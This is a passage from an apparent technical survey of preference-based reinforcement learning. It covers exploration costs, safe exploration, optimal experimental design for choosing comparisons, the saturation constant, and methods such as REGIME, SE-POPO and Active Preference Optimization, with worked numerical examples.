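A's total loss is smaller once people have used the policy more than 2,250 times. A popular language model reaches that number almost immediately, but a controller for one unusual experiment may never reach it.

The calculation weights a loss in training and a loss in use equally. If a training loss matters w times as much, the threshold becomes 2,250·w uses, so A is better from the first use when w = 0 but only after 225,000 uses when w = 100.

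It also assumes that learning stops when training ends. Suppose B keeps collecting labels while people use it, and its loss per use after N uses is 5/(100 + N), which starts at the same 0.05. After 10,000 uses, B has lost about 33 in total, while A has lost 200 and never catches up. A separate exploration phase is therefore most attractive when feedback is available only before release.

### When training losses count

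In a simulator, w is close to zero. Bubeck and colleagues developed their measure of suboptimality with computer Go in mind, where simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one. The cart-pole training curves in a later section also come from a simulator, so w is close to zero there too.

Paid annotators are a similar case. Liu and colleagues argue that the quality of the responses they compare doesn't matter, as long as the labels help the learner find a good policy cheaply. Bad responses can still waste labels if they are all bad in the same way. Liu and colleagues also report that, even in this setting, the best choice was not a pure-exploration rule by Das and colleagues, which compares the responses whose preference is most uncertain.

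When a system learns from live users, the quality of every response matters. Liu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which sometimes asks users to choose between two responses, both of which are meant to be good. Cumulative regret fits this case well because the user has to read both. But Brunskill and colleagues point out that a social media company may accept a temporary loss of engagement during an experiment if the experiment helps it find a better long-term strategy sooner.

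Bubeck and colleagues use medical trials to illustrate cumulative regret, because the participants are seriously ill and a wrong treatment is very harmful. Brunskill and colleagues use monitored trials to illustrate pure exploration, because doctors can watch for bad reactions and many more patients will receive the treatment later. The two positions are compatible because Bubeck and colleagues have a large w in mind, and Brunskill and colleagues a large N.

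This calculation is harder to apply to a physical robot. A hundred rounds that each lose 1 add as much to the cumulative regret as one crash that loses 100, but the crash may destroy the only robot and end the training. For this kind of harm, a limit on what the learner may try is more suitable than a penalty.

### Exploring under a safety limit

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds such a limit to reward-free exploration. The learner knows the cost of each action in each state. For the cart, the cost could be 1 for hitting the end of the track and 0 otherwise. The policy's expected total cost must stay within a fixed limit in every round.

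A learner that starts with no information cannot guarantee this, so Huang and colleagues also give it a baseline policy that is known to stay within the limit with some room to spare. Engineers often have one already, such as a rule-based driving controller. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the baseline with a few random actions mixed in, and estimate the transitions from the data.
2. Use the estimates to compute each policy's expected cost, along with an upper bound on the error. Stay with the baseline until its own error bound is small enough.
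3. After that, allow any policy whose estimated cost plus error bound is within the limit, less a small allowance for the random actions.
4. Run the allowed policy with the largest error bound, again with a few random actions, and update the estimates. Stop when no allowed policy has a large error bound.

Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of hitting the end of the track, and the random actions add at most one percentage point. A policy with an estimated risk of 2% and an error bound of one point is allowed. A policy with an error bound of six points can't be used yet, even if its estimated risk is only 1%.

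Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used during exploration breaks the safety limit. Afterwards, the learner can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward, and even for a different safety limit if enough policies satisfy it. Up to constant factors, the method needs no more trajectories than the best methods without a limit.

The result is less surprising because the limit applies to the expected cost. Suppose the baseline hits the end of the track in 1% of runs and a risky policy does so in 31%. A learner that picks the risky policy one time in ten has an overall risk of 4%, which a 5% limit allows, and it still gathers data about the risky policy. For the same reason, a learner that is guaranteed never to violate the limit can still crash. A 5% limit permits about 500 crashes in 10,000 trajectories.

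If even one crash is unacceptable, the limit has to be close to zero and the baseline safer still. The gap between them is then small, so the learner has to follow the baseline for longer. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many trajectories before the learner can try anything else.

The method also requires someone to define the costs in advance. That may be easy for the cart, where a crash is simple to define even if good balancing is not. For a language model talking to live users, a harmful response is often as hard to define as a good one. The learner would have to estimate the costs from people's answers, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

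## What makes a comparison informative

A learner that doesn't have to earn reward while it trains can ask an annotator to compare any two trajectories it can produce, even low-reward ones. To choose comparisons well, it has to predict how informative each one will be. For a linear reward, the statistical theory of experimental design offers a simple way to do this. The method works less well when the annotator's answer is obvious in advance, and much of the recent theory deals with that problem.

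### The design matrix

Let x be the feature difference of a labelled pair, as before. The design matrix is

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, summed over all pairs labelled so far.

Each xxᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of x times the j-th. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that keeps V invertible before the data cover every direction. The labels don't appear in V, so a learner can compute how a comparison would change V before anyone answers it.

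The uncertainty of a feature difference x is xᵀV⁻¹x. It is large when x points in a direction that earlier comparisons barely tested. Comparing the same pair n times reduces its uncertainty from u to u/(1 + nu).

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

throughout training. Here θ̂ is the current maximum-likelihood estimate, and after t comparisons β² is on the order of κ·(log(1/δ) + d·log(t/d)) + λ. The weights that satisfy the inequality form the confidence ellipsoid, a region centred on θ̂ that is narrow in well-tested directions and long in the others. The estimated reward gap of a pair can then be wrong by at most β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), so the learner has to cut the uncertainty to a quarter to halve the error bound.

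### Learning about good policies from a terrible one

Suppose there are two features and three policies: a good one, G = (1, 0), one nearly as good, O = (0.9, 0.1), and a terrible one, T = (−1, 1). Each policy always produces a trajectory with these features. The true weights are (1, 0), so the policies are worth 1, 0.9 and −1. The learner doesn't know the weights and wants to find out whether G is better than O. It starts with V = I, so the feature difference between G and O, (0.1, −0.1), has an uncertainty of 0.02.

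| Pair compared | Uncertainty of G against O afterwards | Determinant of V afterwards | Mean true value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and T | 0.0050 | 6.00 | 0 |
| O and T | 0.0055 | 5.42 | −0.05 |
| G and O | 0.0196 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

Comparing G with T once reduces the uncertainty by three quarters, while comparing G with O directly reduces it by only 2%. If w₁ and w₂ are the two weights, the gap between G and O is 0.1·(w₁ − w₂), which is tiny whatever the weights are. The gap between G and T is 2w₁ − w₂. The feature difference between G and T points in almost the same direction as the one between G and O but is about 16 times as long, so comparing G with T tests nearly the same combination of weights on a much larger scale.

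Reducing the uncertainty to 0.005 would take 150 direct comparisons of G with O. Each one adds 0.05 to the cumulative regret, or 7.5 in total, whereas the single comparison with T adds 1. Running a terrible policy once can therefore be the better choice even when the learner is judged on the reward it loses while learning.

Comparing G with T gives information about 2w₁ − w₂ rather than w₁ − w₂, so no number of these comparisons can push the uncertainty below 0.002. The result also depends on starting from V = I, which in effect assumes that neither weight is very large. Without that assumption, an answer about 2w₁ − w₂ would not narrow the possible values of w₁ − w₂.

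### Choosing a whole set of comparisons

A learner that can request many labels needs a single score for the whole matrix V. D-optimal design uses log det V as the score and picks the comparisons that maximize it. For a fixed β, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det V), so a larger determinant means a smaller set of plausible weights.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this also limits the uncertainty of each pair. Suppose a share π(x) of the labels goes to candidate pairs with feature difference x, and let M = Σ π(x)·xxᵀ. If the shares maximize log det M, the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over all candidate pairs is exactly d, the number of features. No other shares give a lower maximum, because the average of xᵀM⁻¹x, weighted by the shares, is always d. With n labels divided this way, the uncertainty of every pair is at most d/n. This bound doesn't depend on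 the number of candidate pairs, which is useful for language models because they can produce an enormous number of responses.

For the three policies, the optimal division gives each pair a third of the labels, and xᵀM⁻¹x equals 2 for every pair. The pair G and O gets as many labels as G and T because the theorem leaves out the λI term and concerns proportions, not the order of the questions. With a very large budget, the comparisons with T will already have settled the long direction, and the remaining uncertainty lies in the short one.

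With a limited budget, each pair must receive a whole number of labels, and finding the best allocation is a hard combinatorial problem. A greedy method adds one comparison at a time, always the one that increases the determinant most. Since

det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V)·(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x),

this is simply the pair with the highest current uncertainty. Starting from V = I, the greedy method compares G with T 58 times before another pair becomes equally uncertain.

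Comparisons have diminishing returns, because each one adds less to log det V when the learner already has similar ones. Functions with this property are called submodular, and greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain for them. This guarantee applies to the logarithm, so if the best set of comparisons multiplies the determinant by 1,000, greedy selection is guaranteed to multiply it by only about 79. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this greedy method to select from batches of cart-pole trajectories, and REGIME applies the same measure of uncertainty to pairs of policies. Later sections cover both.

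### When the features don't carry over

Comparing G with T is useful only because the same two weights determine the value of all three policies. Suppose instead that each policy has its own feature, so that G = (1, 0, 0), O = (0, 1, 0) and T = (0, 0, 1). The uncertainty of G against O starts at 2. Comparing G with T lowers it to 1.67, and comparing G with O lowers it to 0.67. The direct comparison is now better because comparing G with T provides no information about O.

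An incomplete set of features is more dangerous, because the learner gets no warning. Suppose the annotator also dislikes jerky movements, which neither of the original features measures, and G is jerky enough to lose 0.2. O is now better than G, at 0.9 against 0.8. A learner that only compares G with T still finds that G usually wins, fits weights in the direction (2, −1) and ranks G above O. Each label narrows its ellipsoid along that direction, even though the ranking is wrong.

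*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) suggests taking the features for language models from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. Comparisons between bad responses then help to rank good ones only if the features represent what makes a response good. A formula based on V can't show whether they do, because it takes the features as given.

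### Predictable answers

The design matrix counts every label in full, even if its answer was predictable. To correct for this, we can weight each label by p(1 − p), the measure of information from the earlier discussion of borderline methods. At a reward gap of z, it equals the slope of the sigmoid,

σ′(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

Multiplying the uncertainty of a pair by this slope gives its slope-weighted information.

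In the three-policy example, G beats T by 2, where the slope is 0.105, and beats O by 0.1, where the slope is 0.249. With V = I, the slope-weighted information is 0.52 for G against T and 0.005 for G against O, so the comparison with T is still about a hundred times as informative, despite the lower slope. If we also weight each comparison in V by its slope, one label on G and T reduces the uncertainty of G against O from 0.02 to 0.0138, rather than to 0.005 as the table above suggests.

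Multiplying the true weights by 5 makes the annotator more consistent but leaves the ranking unchanged. The gap between G and T becomes 10, and the annotator would choose T only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The slope-weighted information of that pair falls to about 0.0002, while G against O still provides 0.0047, so the learner should compare the two good policies directly. The two pairs are about equally informative when the multiplier is 3.5.

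The closest pairs are not always best, because along any one direction, a longer feature difference increases both the gap and the uncertainty. The information is therefore proportional to the gap squared times the slope.

| Reward gap | Probability that the annotator prefers the better trajectory | 1/slope | Gap² × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 0.17 |
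| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 0.0045 |

The product peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the annotator prefers the better trajectory 92% of the time. With the weights multiplied by 5, a policy a quarter of the way from G to T would score 2.5 lower than G, and comparing the two would provide nearly five times as much information as comparing G with O. The best policy to compare with G is therefore one that is clearly worse but still sometimes preferred.

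Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a related criticism of D-optimal design. They want the learner to predict the better response in every pair, which only requires getting the sign of each reward gap right. If the interval for a gap runs from 1 to 5, the pair needs no more labels, even though the interval is wide. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrower but leaves the sign unknown. D-optimal design considers only the widths. Zhao and Jun instead divide each interval's width, computed with a slope-weighted matrix, by the size of the gap, and choose the comparisons that minimize the largest ratio. Their algorithm estimates the gaps as it goes, because they aren't known in advance.

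They conclude that near-ties are the informative pairs to query. In the three-policy example, their ratio identifies G against O as the pair most in need of attention, at 1.41 compared with 1.12 for G against T (with V = I and no slope weights). But at the original scale, asking about T is still the best way to resolve that near-tie. Querying the near-tie itself is best when other pairs carry little information about it, as with separate features, or when the answers to those other pairs are too predictable.

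### The saturation constant

The third column of the table gives the saturation constant, κ, when the largest possible reward gap is the number in the first column. κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(⟨w, x⟩) over all weights w and feature differences x that the analysis allows. It is at least 4 and grows roughly as e^z, where z is the largest possible gap.

The constant κ appears because the proofs first bound the error in the learner's label predictions and then convert this into a bound on the error in rewards. Where the sigmoid is almost flat, a small error in the predicted probability can mean a large error in the reward. The number of labels is proportional to κ in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' guarantee and to κ² in the guarantee for REGIME. Increasing the largest gap from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the number of labels by about 4,300 in the first guarantee and about 19 million in the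 second.

These are worst-case figures. One possible pair with a gap of 10 is enough to make κ 22,000, even if the learner never queries it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues calculate the range from the largest allowed weights and the longest possible feature difference, which increases with trajectory length. Doubling the length can double the largest gap and so roughly square κ. A learner may do much better than its guarantee if most of the pairs it compares have reasonably small gaps.

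Das and colleagues use the slope-weighted matrix in their theory, but their bound on suboptimality still contains a factor of √κ. They believe this factor is unavoidable because suboptimality measures lost reward. A learner that only had to win comparisons could ignore differences on the flat part of the curve, but two responses that both almost always beat a third may still differ a lot in reward.

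### Optimal design for prompts and responses

Most results on choosing comparisons concern one-step bandit problems. Das and colleagues study a learner that chooses both the prompt and the two responses. They first show how a learner that picks prompts at random can fail.

The example has N prompts with two responses each. For N = 1,000, the true weights are 13.8·(0.5, 0.87). The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for 999 of the prompts and (−0.5, 0.87) for the last one. The better response's reward is always higher by 6.9, so the annotator chooses it 99.9% of the time.

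Suppose the learner collects ten labels on random prompts. With probability at least 98%, all ten prompts are ordinary and the annotator picks the better response every time. The best-fitting weights, with their length capped at the true value, are then (13.8, 0). They rank the responses correctly for every ordinary prompt but choose the wrong one for the unusual prompt, losing 6.9 in reward.

A learner that always queries the most uncertain pair avoids this mistake. If V starts as the identity and the first query is about an ordinary prompt, the uncertainty is then 0.5 for the other ordinary prompts and 0.875 for the unusual one, so the learner queries the unusual prompt next. If the annotator answers both queries correctly, which happens 99.8% of the time, the capped fit recovers the true weights exactly.

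Das and colleagues show that random sampling can fail, but their result depends on scoring a policy by its worst prompt. If users sent all the prompts equally often, the average loss would be only 0.007. The proof also requires far fewer labels than prompts, and a random learner has an even chance of sampling the unusual prompt within about 700 labels. So the example makes a good case for active selection when rare prompts matter as much as common ones, but it doesn't show that random sampling performs badly on average.

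Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, queries the prompt and pair of responses with the highest slope-weighted uncertainty. After T labels, it averages its past reward estimates and picks the best response under that average. The suboptimality on the worst prompt is at most on the order of d·√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Das and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues, which picks one of the two responses at random. A random response almost always loses, so the annotator's answer provides little information, and the bound for that method grows with κ instead of √κ. In their language model experiments, Das and colleagues use the unweighted matrix because it takes less computation to update.

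A learner can also choose its pairs before it sees any labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) analyses a learner that draws its pairs from an approximately optimal design. It assumes that reward gaps lie between −2 and 2, where the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.1. Every label then carries at least 40% as much information as an even choice between the same features, so a learner that ignores the slopes loses little. But the assumption excludes any pair where the annotator prefers one response with more than 88% probability, and many pairs are like this, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a simple question.

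The main theorem also requires at least d² labels, which is about 262,000 for a final layer with 512 parameters, the size that Cercola and colleagues used.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends optimal design from pairs to lists. A list might contain several answers to one question, which the annotator either scores or ranks. The design assigns a share of the labels to each list. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so a good choice of lists can save annotators a lot of reading. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their algorithms on question-answering data sets. Zhao and Jun point out that the shares are fixed in advance, so the learner can't change them when early labels reveal which questions are hard.

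### Comparing single actions

Long trajectories allow large reward gaps, so one remedy for saturation is to compare something shorter. Zhan and colleagues propose a version of REGIME in which the annotator sees one state and two possible actions. The annotator judges each action by its advantage, which is the total reward from taking that action and then following the best policy, minus the total reward from following the best policy all along. The best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative advantage. The annotator prefers action a to action b with probability σ(A(a) − A(b)), where A is the advantage.

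For each time step, the method chooses pairs of policies whose actions differ in directions that the data don't yet cover. It runs one policy from each pair to reach a state, draws an action from both policies there, and asks the annotator to compare the two actions. It then estimates the advantages with logistic regression. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, so the method doesn't need a separate planning step.

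The guarantee has the same form as before, but its constant depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest total reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for each second that the pole stays up, and a trajectory lasts 10 seconds. Total rewards can differ by 10, which makes κ 22,000. If the best policy can recover from any single bad push while losing at most 1 in reward, the constant for actions is 5.1. The bound depends on the square of the constant, so the required number of labels falls by a factor of about 19 million. The learner needs a separate set of labels for each time step, but other terms in the bound shrink by more than enough to compensate.

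The improvement disappears if even one mistake is unrecoverable. When the pole is about to fall with 9 seconds left, a wrong push loses all 9 remaining points, so the constant is about 8,100 even if such moments are rare. Driving near a cliff would have the same problem.

To compare two pushes by their advantages, the annotator also has to know how the best policy would continue after each one. Judging which of two finished trajectories went better doesn't require this. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the advantages are linear in known features, which a linear reward doesn't ensure because advantages depend on the transitions as well.

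This remedy doesn't help when a language model's whole response counts as one action. There are no later steps, so the gap in advantage between two responses equals their gap in reward.

### Comparing with a stronger opponent

Another remedy is to keep comparing whole responses but choose the second response more carefully. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that several methods for language models draw one response from the current policy and the other from the starting model. As the policy improves, its response is preferred in nearly every comparison, so the labels are no longer useful for improving it further.

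Suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the starting model's response has a reward of 0. The candidates beat it with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.99988. We would need about 28,000 labels on each candidate before the difference in their win rates was as large as its standard error. Against an opponent with a reward of 9, the candidates win with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50, and about 8 labels each would be enough.

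The learner has no such opponent at the start, so Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, builds one in stages:

1. Use the starting model as the opponent.
2. In each round, draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask the annotator to compare them.
3. Update the policy to fit all the labels of the stage so far, with a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent more often.
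4. After a fixed number of rounds, make a random mixture of the policies from this stage the new opponent, and start the next stage.

The bonus in step 3 is a form of optimism, but it rewards a high estimated probability of winning instead of a high estimated reward. The difference matters when the opponent is weak. Raising a response's estimated reward from 9 to 20 then hardly affects the fit to the labels, so a bonus based on reward encourages large overestimates. A bonus based on the probability of winning gives little reason to overestimate, because the same change raises that probability by only about 0.0001.

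Even against a weak opponent, a stage can find a policy that earns a constant amount more reward. If R is the range of possible rewards, about R stages are enough to bring the opponent close to the best policy. Chen and colleagues prove that once a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. Converting probabilities to rewards therefore no longer involves an exponential factor.

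The resulting guarantee requires on the order of d·R⁷/ε² labels, times a factor logarithmic in the number of candidate reward functions. This bound shows that a method can avoid exponential growth in R, which Xie and colleagues had left as an open question. It doesn't necessarily mean fewer labels for realistic problems, though. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million while e^R is only 22,000, and R⁷ drops below e^R only when R exceeds about 21. Compared with a bound that contains κ², the new bound becomes smaller when R is between 6 and 7. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the response pair, although Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to more general models.

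They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a separate reward model in place of human annotators. They compared it with iterative DPO, which relies on the policy's own randomness to explore, and with XPO, the optimistic method of Xie and colleagues. Each method had three rounds of training.

| Measure after three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
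| Average reward on those prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, different judge | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO comes first on all three measures of quality, but its lead over XPO on the held-out prompts is only 0.3 percentage points. Its lead is larger on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of instructions, even though AlpacaEval uses a different judge from the one whose preferences the model learned. The experiments also used a simplified bonus. The full bonus requires sampling new responses from the policy during each update, which was too slow, so Chen and colleagues kept only the part that makes the opponent's responses less likely. They note that this part encourages longer answers.

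A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates the choice of opponent. They trained two models with iterative DPO. The first drew both responses from the latest policy, and the second drew one of the two from the starting model. After three rounds their win rates were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the first model's average reward was −0.02 and the second's was −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, contradicting its text and main results.) The second model had learned to beat the starting model reliably, and its reward distribution barely changed between the second and third rounds.

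## Collecting trajectories before asking for any preference

A learner can compute the design matrix without labels, so it can plan every comparison in advance and ask the annotators only once. In a task with many steps, it first has to find out which policies produce informative trajectories. Zhan and colleagues use reward-free exploration for this in REGIME.

### REGIME step by step

1. Explore without a reward and estimate the transition probabilities.
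2. Use the estimated model to compute the average features φ̂(π) of each candidate policy π. Find the two policies whose feature difference has the highest uncertainty, add that difference to the design matrix, and repeat until there are N pairs.
3. Run both policies of each pair once in the real environment and record the trajectories.
4. Ask annotators to label all N pairs.
5. Fit the reward weights to the labels by maximum likelihood, with a cap on their length.
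6. Return the policy with the highest estimated value, ⟨θ̂, φ̂(π)⟩.

Step 2 uses only the model, so it needs no annotator or new trajectories. Suppose the model predicts that a steady cart policy keeps the pole up for 10 seconds with a drift of 2, a wandering policy for 9 seconds with a drift of 6, and a clumsy policy for 2 seconds with a drift of 1. If the design matrix starts as the identity, the uncertainties change as follows.

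| Pair | Feature difference | At the start | After one choice | After two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering and clumsy | (7, 5) | 74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Steady and clumsy | (8, 1) | 65 | 15.4 | 0.94 |
| Wandering and steady | (−1, 4) | 17 | 14.7 | 1.79 |

REGIME chooses the wandering and clumsy policies first, then the steady and clumsy ones, and then the wandering and steady ones.

Average features are the right basis for this choice because a policy's true value depends only on them. If every policy had the same average drift, the weight on drift could not affect which policy is best, so the learner would not need to estimate it. The recorded trajectories vary around these averages, and on average this variation adds information, because the expected outer product of a random feature difference equals the outer product of its mean plus its covariance.

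### Why the number of labels does not depend on the number of states

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is at most ε suboptimal if the number of labelled pairs N is at least on the order of

λκ²B²R²H⁴d²·log(1/δ)/ε², with λ ≥ 4HR²,

and the transition model is accurate enough. Here d is the number of features at each time step, H is the number of steps, and B and R are caps on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors at each step. Without the caps, the horizon and the logarithms, this is κ²d²/ε². (The paper prints κ as if it grew like e^(2r), where r is the largest total reward, but its definition and later discussion imply e^r. The examples below use e^r.)

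We can reconstruct the main terms from the design matrix. When a learner always picks the most uncertain pair, the uncertainties of its N choices add up to roughly d, ignoring logarithms. The highest uncertainty never rises, so after N choices it is at most about d/N. The squared error in an estimated reward gap is at most β² times the uncertainty. In this analysis β² is on the order of κ²d, so the squared error is at most about κ²d²/N, which falls to ε² when N reaches κ²d²/ε². The bound covers the gap between the best policy and the policy that REGIME returns, because those two policies were a candidate pair in step 2.

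This calculation doesn't involve the number of states, because the labels only have to determine the reward weights. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a tighter confidence ellipsoid, in which β² grows with κ instead of κ². With it, the same argument would probably reduce the requirement to κd²/ε² labels.

The number of states matters in step 1, where the learner must estimate S next-state probabilities for each of the SA combinations of state and action. With Jin and colleagues' exploration method, this takes on the order of S²Ad/ε² trajectories, again without horizon factors. The factor of d appears because the theorem requires the model's error to shrink in proportion to ε/√d. The factor of S² is unavoidable because a model that is accurate for every policy also prepares the learner for every reward, so Ridel and Cohen's lower bound applies.

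The number of labels is independent of the number of states only if a few features can describe the reward. If every state-action pair has its own reward weight, d equals SA and the number of labels grows with S².

### When every pair needs a label

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a learner that runs two policies in every round, receives a label on their trajectories, and updates both its reward estimate and its transition model before the next round. It therefore needs as many labels as pairs of trajectories, including pairs that it runs mainly to learn the transitions. Zhan and colleagues put this number at

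(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε².

REGIME runs the same total number of pairs but needs labels only for the second term. The next table gives figures for 2 actions, 2 features and ε = 0.1, with total rewards between 0 and 1, which makes κ 5.1. They leave out constants, logarithms and powers of the horizon.

| States | Pairs for learning transitions | Labels with REGIME | Labels when every pair needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
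| 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 4 million | 10,000 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 10,000 | 400 million |

The reduction in labels also depends on κ. If total rewards range from 0 to 5, κ is 150 and REGIME needs about 9 million labels. With 100 states, labelling every pair would take 13 million, so separating the two tasks reduces the number of labels by only about 30%. The reduction is large when S²A is much larger than κ²d.

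These figures are useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning an experiment. If we restore the horizon factors for 10 steps, with B and R equal to 1, the label count rises from 10,000 to about 4 billion.

The comparison also depends on which bound we use for the earlier method. Its abstract gives a regret bound that converts to roughly (S²d + d² + SA)/ε² pairs, ignoring horizon factors. That is fewer than Zhan and colleagues' figure by up to a factor of A, so REGIME may need more trajectories than the earlier method. The earlier method also covers more kinds of reward. REGIME requires the total reward to be a sum over steps, while Pacchiano and colleagues allow features of a whole trajectory that don't add up over its steps, such as whether the cart returned to the centre after leaving it. With these features, the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier.

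A learner can also use fewer labels without collecting all its trajectories first, by asking for a label only when it is still uncertain about the reward gap. Wang, Liu and Jin's P2R (2023) works this way. Part of REGIME's advantage in the table arises only because the earlier protocol collects a label in every round, even when the learner doesn't need one.

### A version without a transition model

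Estimating a probability for every next state becomes impossible when there are too many states to list. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose a second version, REGIME-lin, for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, the probability of each next state and the reward are both linear in the same known features of the current state and action.

REGIME needs the transition model only to compute each policy's average features, and we can treat each of these averages as a policy's value under an invented reward. To find the cart's average drift at step 3, for example, we can invent a reward equal to the drift at step 3 and zero at every other step. The expected total of this reward is the number we want. REGIME-lin works as follows:

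1. Run K trajectories with a reward that is high for features the learner has rarely seen. This reward comes from a design matrix for single steps, so it falls as the data accumulate.
2. For each candidate policy, each step and each feature, estimate the policy's value under the corresponding invented reward. The method works backwards from the last step and uses least-squares regression on the recorded data.
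3. Choose policy pairs, run them, collect labels and fit the weights as before.
4. Estimate every policy's value under the fitted reward with the same regression, and return the best policy.

The number of labels is still on the order of κ²d²/ε². The number of exploration trajectories is on the order of d⁵/ε² times the logarithm of the effective number of candidate policies. For policies that choose actions by a linear score with some randomness, that logarithm is roughly proportional to d, so the number of trajectories is about d⁶/ε². Neither number depends on S, but the exploration bound also contains a factor of at least H⁹, which is a billion for 10 steps.

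Under the linear assumption, the bound may still depend indirectly on the number of states, S. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) cites a result by Lee and Oh that the number of features a linear MDP needs, d, can grow with S. When it does, a bound of d⁶ is worse than one of S².

### Is it worth separating collection from labelling?

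Collecting trajectories before asking for preferences saves annotators' time. At four seconds per answer, roughly what Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed, 10,000 labels take one person 11 hours, or 20 people about half an hour. If the learner needed a minute to update its policy after every label, the annotators would also spend a week waiting. With REGIME, engineers can also adjust the reward fitting and the planning after the annotators have finished.

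However, a learner can get most of this benefit with batches. If it updates after every 100 labels, the total waiting time drops from a week to 100 minutes, and the early answers can still influence later questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collect labels in batches for this reason.

A stronger argument for full separation is that the same trajectories can be reused for other rewards. Steier describes a robot arm that has to perform dozens of tasks, each with its own reward. Suppose there are 20 tasks in the problem with 100 states. REGIME explores once, with about 4 million pairs of trajectories, and then needs 10,000 labels for each task, or 200,000 in total. A method that starts again for each task and labels every pair needs about 80 million pairs and as many labels. Reuse works only if all the rewards are linear in the same features. If a new task depends on how smoothly the arm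 moves and no feature measures smoothness, the learner has to choose new pairs and may have to explore again.

Separation also prevents the learner from using early labels to avoid predictable comparisons, because REGIME fixes the whole list of pairs before anyone answers.

Zhan and colleagues call their assumption about the transition model mild because the model only has to be accurate on average over the states that a policy visits. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues consider it stronger than their own assumption of an RL oracle. This seems the better description, since REGIME needs a model that is accurate for every candidate policy, while an RL oracle only has to find one good policy for a given reward. The required accuracy is also very high. For 10 steps, 2 features and ε = 0.1, with B and R equal to 1, the theorem allows an average error in the next-state probabilities of only about 0.00001.

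The hardest part of REGIME to carry out is choosing the policy pairs. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, policies that never act at random, and REGIME has to find the most uncertain pair among them. Planning for a known reward is still easy, because standard algorithms can choose the best action one step at a time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that no such shortcut exists in general for finding the most uncertain pair, even with few states. Theorem 1 bounds the number of trajectories and labels, but not the computing time.

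Pavlovic and colleagues make the same objection and avoid the search by adding random noise to the value estimates. Their method runs in polynomial time. It also allows smooth nonlinear rewards and transitions, because it replaces the fixed list of features with a kernel, a known function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. However, it needs a label in every round, and its guarantee improves slowly. For a moderately smooth kernel (a decay parameter of 3), the bound on average regret falls as K^(−1/6), where K is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many labels. For linear rewards, halving the error takes only four times as many.

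### Two designs that avoid policy pairs

Two other methods combine reward-free exploration with human feedback, and neither has to search over pairs of policies. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) ask a teacher about single actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) propose BSAD, which finds the best action in each state through repeated comparisons, without estimating a reward.

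| Method | What one label says | All labels at once? | Reward estimate? | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGIME | Which of two trajectories is better | Yes | Yes | At most ε suboptimal |
| Kong and Yang | Whether one action is good or bad | Yes | Yes | At most ε suboptimal |
| BSAD | Which of two batches of trajectories has the higher average reward | No | No | Exactly optimal |

### Asking whether an action is good

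Kong and Yang assume that every action in every state has a reward of either 1 or 0. The teacher labels an action "good" or "bad" when asked, and is right with probability above ½ + Δ, for some fixed margin Δ. If Δ is 0.3, for example, the teacher is right more than 80% of the time for every action.

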